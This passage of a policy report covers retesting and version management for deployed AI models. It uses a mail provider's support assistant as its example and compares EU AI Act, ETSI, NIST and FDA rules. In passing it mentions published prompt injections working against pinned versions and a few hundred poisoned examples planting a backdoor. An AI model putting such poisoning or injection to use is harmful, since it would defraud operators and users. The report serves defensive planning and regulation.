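- an overlap period long enough to test, fine-tune and gradually release the replacement, with the old version still available for rollback
- prompt reports of incidents that may have affected the customer's requests, including the times and model names
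- an identifier in each response that changes whenever the model or serving software changes
- permission to run security tests, and access to token probabilities for monitoring

Small customers may not be able to negotiate any of this. Microsoft says it does not extend retirement dates, though OpenAI sometimes offers dedicated capacity after a shutdown and AWS allows private arrangements between customers and model makers. A customer that can't get acceptable terms could run a model with public parameters on its own servers. It would then control every update but also take over the supplier's share of the monitoring.

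### Pinning a version or updating automatically

Pinning keeps the provider's tests, alarm thresholds and records of normal behaviour useful for longer, but it also leaves the model's weaknesses open. Anthropic's current main models each have an earliest retirement date about a year after release, so an attacker can study the same parameters for at least that long. Once someone publishes a working prompt injection, it may work against every customer who has pinned that version. The supplier's safety classifiers are not pinned, so the supplier can still update them to block some attacks.

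Automatic updates deliver fixes without any work by the customer, but they can also introduce new weaknesses, as Gemma 3 did in Mitra's tests, and leave customers little time to find them. Microsoft notifies customers at least two weeks before a new version becomes the default, and deployments set to follow the default then switch automatically. Two weeks might be enough for the regression suite and a short search for new attacks, but probably not for a full gate, new alarm thresholds and a staged release.

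Pinning the model version is usually the better choice for an assistant that can issue refunds, provided that the mail provider starts testing the successor before it receives a retirement notice. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. That 60-day notice is shorter than the mail provider's 13-week fine-tuning cycle. If the mail provider tests each successor soon after release, it can switch when the results are good and still have the old version to return to. It can also run its daily attacks against a moving alias such as "chat-latest", with no customers connected, to get an early indication of how newer models respond.

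The provider may need to switch sooner if a new attack on the pinned version is published. It can first try a filter or disconnect the affected tool, as it would with its own model. If neither is practical and the new version resists the attack, switching after a shorter test may be safer than staying on the pinned version for another month.

The provider must also decide what happens if it misses a retirement date. Microsoft lets customers choose between moving to the replacement automatically and letting the deployment stop. Stopping is safer when the model is connected to the refund tool, because staff can answer customers by hand for a day, whereas an untested model could pay out money before anyone notices the change. An assistant that only drafts replies for staff to check could reasonably use the automatic setting.

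## What do laws and standards require when a model is changed?

The main AI rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States do not require the mail provider to retest its spam filter after each weekly retraining. The strictest rules apply to uses that could seriously harm people, such as hiring and medical diagnosis, and to companies that build the largest general-purpose models, while much of the rest is voluntary.

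### Which parts of the EU AI Act apply now

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and the Act's duties start on different dates. An amending law has since postponed most of the duties on "high-risk" systems. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| Rule | What it covers | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | The most powerful general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission since 2 August 2026 |
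| Article 15 | Security and feedback loops in high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices |
| Articles 43 and 72 | New assessments after a change; monitoring after sale | 2 August 2026, but only on paper |

The last row is odd because the amendment, as published on EUR-Lex, postpones only some sections of the Act, and Articles 43 and 72 are not in them. But both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so the two articles probably have no practical effect yet.

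According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready in time. It exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply to them, until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption gives a company a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even if retraining would fix a known weakness.

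The mail provider's spam filter and support assistant are unlikely to count as high-risk under the AI Act, but a tool for ranking job applicants built with its language model would. Schnurr (2026) concludes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a company in a similar case would take on the duties of the tool's developer, or "provider" in the Act's terms.

### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to maintain consistent accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, so passing a test at launch is not enough. A recruitment tool that became more accurate after retraining but much easier to manipulate could break this rule. Developers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and retraining can make that figure wrong.

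The article separately requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which a model's outputs affect the data it later receives, or reduce it as far as possible. For example, the recruitment tool might rank applicants, and managers might hire those at the top. Training the tool on the list of people hired could then reinforce its earlier rankings, even if they did not reflect merit.

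That rule concerns biased outputs. The cybersecurity rule covers false feedback from attackers and requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no acceptable attack success rate but requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. For now, developers have to set and defend their own limits.

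If a system meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, it also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act.

### When a retrained model counts as a new system

Before selling a high-risk system, its developer must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same customer goes on using the system. Schnurr sets out the definition, which amounts to two questions:

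1. Did the original assessment foresee or plan the change? If so, the change is not a substantial modification.
2. If not, does the change affect compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alter the purpose for which the developer had the system assessed? Either is enough to make it substantial.

The Act's explanatory notes, called recitals, are broader. *Recital 128* covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not override its articles. If "may affect" were the test, almost any unplanned retraining could qualify, because harmless fine-tuning often weakened safeguards in Fraser and colleagues' experiments.

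Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after release also do not count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and documented them. Scheduled retraining is different from continuous learning, but the first question in the definition should cover it if the developer planned it. Schnurr reaches this conclusion about a routine update to a hospital's risk model that follows a plan declared beforehand.

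Schnurr considers a retailer that bought a system to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. Using it to judge existing staff for promotion, with new kinds of data and video analysis, would probably be a substantial change. It is unclear whether only retraining it on the latest twelve months of applications would also count if performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. It is also unclear whether lowering the cut-off for the shortlist would count, since this can change the risks without changing any code or training data. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on these questions.

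Assessing each system separately can also miss problems between them. In Schnurr's hospital example, one model estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. Retraining the first model on newer patients makes it more accurate but changes what a given score means, so the second model's alarms may get worse even though that model hasn't changed. The mail provider's monitors can fail in the same way when their thresholds stay fixed.

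### How much must the developer test again?

A substantial modification requires a full new assessment, but not necessarily a repeat of every test. Schnurr cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, which says that manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. This guidance is easier to apply to a machine with a new motor than to a neural network, because fine-tuning a network on one subject can change its behaviour on another. A developer would need at least a short test to show that an aspect is unaffected.

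For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, the developer carries out the new compliance assessment itself. Some biometric systems need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to do this work. Self-assessment shortens the delay after retraining, but it leaves the decision with a company that may want to release the model quickly.

The Act may also restrict staged releases. It exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Schnurr notes that companies often send some users to an updated model to compare it with the current one, and that the legal status of this practice is unclear. For high-risk systems, Article 60 permits real-world tests under certain conditions. The developer of a recruitment tool should therefore check the rules before sending even 1% of applicants to a version it has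 not yet assessed.

The 2026 amendment gives some help to companies that depend on suppliers. If a company substantially modifies another company's high-risk system, it takes over the developer's duties, and the original developer must cooperate by sharing technical documents and known failure modes and, where relevant, giving access for testing. A developer that has clearly ruled out high-risk use of an ordinary system does not have to help a company that turns it into a high-risk one. Suppliers of models for high-risk systems must also set out the necessary information and access in a written agreement. The mail provider could rely on these rules for a recruitment tool, but not for its support assistant.

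### Monitoring and reporting incidents

Article 72 requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and to use the data to check that the system still complies. They must write a monitoring plan and keep it with the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template. The original Act would have made the template binding, but the European Parliament and Council made it voluntary so that companies could adapt their monitoring to their own organisation.

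Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights. The developer must report an incident once it has established a likely link to the system, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 does not require the developer to report an attack that causes none of these harms, even if the attack reveals a weakness that other companies share.

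The article also affects rollback, because a developer investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hinder later analysis of the cause. Keeping an exact copy of the faulty version and its logs makes it easier to switch customers to a safe version quickly without losing evidence.

Other laws can apply to systems that are not high-risk. If the support assistant reveals one customer's home address to another, EU data protection law normally gives the mail provider 72 hours from discovering the breach to notify the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to issue a first warning about a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting.

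### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations could do so. Developers of the models covered must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

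The article does not list the updates that require a new evaluation or set a number of days for reporting. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 agree to send a first report within two days of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days of a serious security breach, ten days of a death and 15 days of other serious harm.

Fine-tuning such a model rarely makes the customer responsible for it under these rules. The Commission's guidelines suggest that responsibility passes to the customer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the mail provider fine-tunes all of its parameters on 100 million, the provider uses roughly 1/150,000 of that compute. The threshold keeps small companies from having to evaluate the whole model, but it is a poor guide to security because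 a few hundred poisoned examples can plant a backdoor with very little compute.

### Do UK and European standards require retesting?

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its voluntary *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* in January 2025. The code became the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards organisation, and the government plans to update the code to match that standard. ETSI adopted the current version of the standard as a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. The standard is also voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

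ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and carry out new security testing. It uses "should", which marks a recommendation in ETSI's documents, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement. The UK code makes the same recommendation. Neither document specifies how large an update must be to count as major.

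Other provisions come closer to requiring a retest. Developers "shall" ensure that every model they release has undergone security testing, and organisations that run a system "shall" test it before deployment. A retrained model that reaches customers is arguably a newly released model, in which case the standard requires some testing but doesn't specify how thorough it must be.

Several of ETSI's requirements would affect the mail provider directly if it adopted the standard:

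- It would have to repeat its checks on data whenever it revised a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. This would apply to the spam filter every week.
- It would have to rerun evaluations on released models that it intended to use, including a supplier's successor to the support assistant's base model.
- It would have to tell users before updating a model. The standard does not say whether a general notice about weekly updates would be enough.
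- It would have to log what users and the system do, but analysing those logs for drift or poisoning is only a recommendation.

ETSI also recommends that developers offer previews and versioned access, so that customers can test a changed model before relying on it. The standard requires plans for managing and recovering from incidents, but it sets no deadline for reporting an attack to a public authority.

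### Voluntary guidance in the United States

NIST is preparing a voluntary guide that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It published a preliminary draft, the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), and took comments until 30 January 2026. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, which uses the government's new term "super intelligence", describes further working sessions in April and May 2026 and lists the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

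A second NIST project adapts SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, to AI. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Presentation* calls these adaptations "control overlays". Federal agencies must use the catalogue, but private companies generally don't have to unless a contract requires it. NIST's 2025 proposal for the overlays included one for organisations that use and fine-tune predictive models, which would suit the spam filter.

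In May 2025 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued guidance on AI data security with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It covers untrustworthy data suppliers, maliciously modified data and drift, and recommends digital signatures and records of where data came from. The guidance is voluntary, though a court or customer might treat it as evidence of good practice.

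### How the FDA approves future retraining in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the new version. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

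The FDA's guidance, first completed in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each version. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan allows retraining every six months on scans from more hospitals, without changing the model's design or purpose. Each new version must find at least 95% of the bleeds in a test set that the developers never use for training, and it must not raise the false-alarm rate by more than one percentage point on any type of scanner.

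The first retrained version finds 96% of bleeds and stays within the false-alarm limit, so the company can release it and keep the results on file. The second finds 97%, but false alarms rise by three points on one scanner. The company cannot release that version under the plan, even though it finds more bleeds. The third also detects tumours, a new purpose outside the plan, so the company would have to submit that version to the FDA.

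The plan sets the limits before anyone knows the results, as a good release gate does. But following it would not reveal that a model had become easier to attack unless the plan also required a new search for attacks and limited the number of new failures. The company would still have to protect its training data, because an attacker who poisoned the data could get a bad model through an approved process.

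### How the rules compare

| Rules | What counts as a significant change | What needs retesting | What needs reporting, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | A new assessment, without repeating tests on unaffected aspects | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days; 2 or 10 days for some |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Article 55 does not define it | Evaluation and adversarial testing | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
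| ETSI standard and UK code (voluntary) | A "major" update, without a definition | New security testing, as a recommendation | Security updates to customers; no deadline for reports to authorities |
| NIST profile, overlays and joint data guidance (voluntary) | No binding definition | No binding test | No binding deadline |
| FDA, medical devices | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that falls outside the authorised plan | The tests in the plan, or those needed for a new submission | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions within 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |

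Most of these definitions depend on the effect of a change, which a developer often can't know without testing. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar definition, and Schnurr points to the Commission's draft guidance on it as a useful model. The guidance's criteria are whether an update creates new ways to attack a product, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. A developer could check these with a short security test and use the result to decide whether a full one is necessary.

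### Should retesting be mandatory?

The main argument for mandatory retesting is that developers can't reliably tell which updates are harmless. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, and Google's Gemma 3 was easier to attack than the previous generation. Customers usually can't inspect a supplier's model, and a company facing a release deadline has a reason to skip tests. A legal duty would also stop careful companies from losing business to rivals that release sooner.

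The strongest objection is that testing delays security fixes. Suppose an attack on the support assistant causes 200 improper refunds a day. A retrained model would stop it, but has a 10% chance of introducing a new weakness that causes 1,000 refunds a day for ten days before staff correct it. A one-day test would halve that chance, and a 14-day test would remove it. The expected number of improper refunds is:

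- immediate release: 0.10 × 10,000 = 1,000
- one-day test: 200 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 700
- 14-day test: 14 × 200 = 2,800

With these invented figures, a short test is better than either extreme. If nobody were exploiting the old weakness yet, waiting would do no harm and the full test would be best. The mail provider could also prevent exploitation by disconnecting the refund tool during the test, so a slow test does not always leave customers exposed.

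Existing rules leave some room for urgent fixes. The Blue Guide allows companies to treat software updates that don't affect compliance as maintenance. The FDA usually requires no new submission for a change that only strengthens cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device. Retraining seldom fits that description, because making a model resist one attack can change its answers to other inputs. Replacing a stolen password or repairing the software that serves the model fits that description much better.

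A mandatory rule could therefore require a short test before an emergency release and a full test within a fixed period afterwards, with the old version ready for rollback. Developers of high-risk systems could include this procedure in their original assessment, so that an urgent retraining counts as a planned change. Regulators would need to keep such plans narrow because, as Schnurr observes, developers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment, and one that permitted "any security improvement" would cover almost any retrained model.
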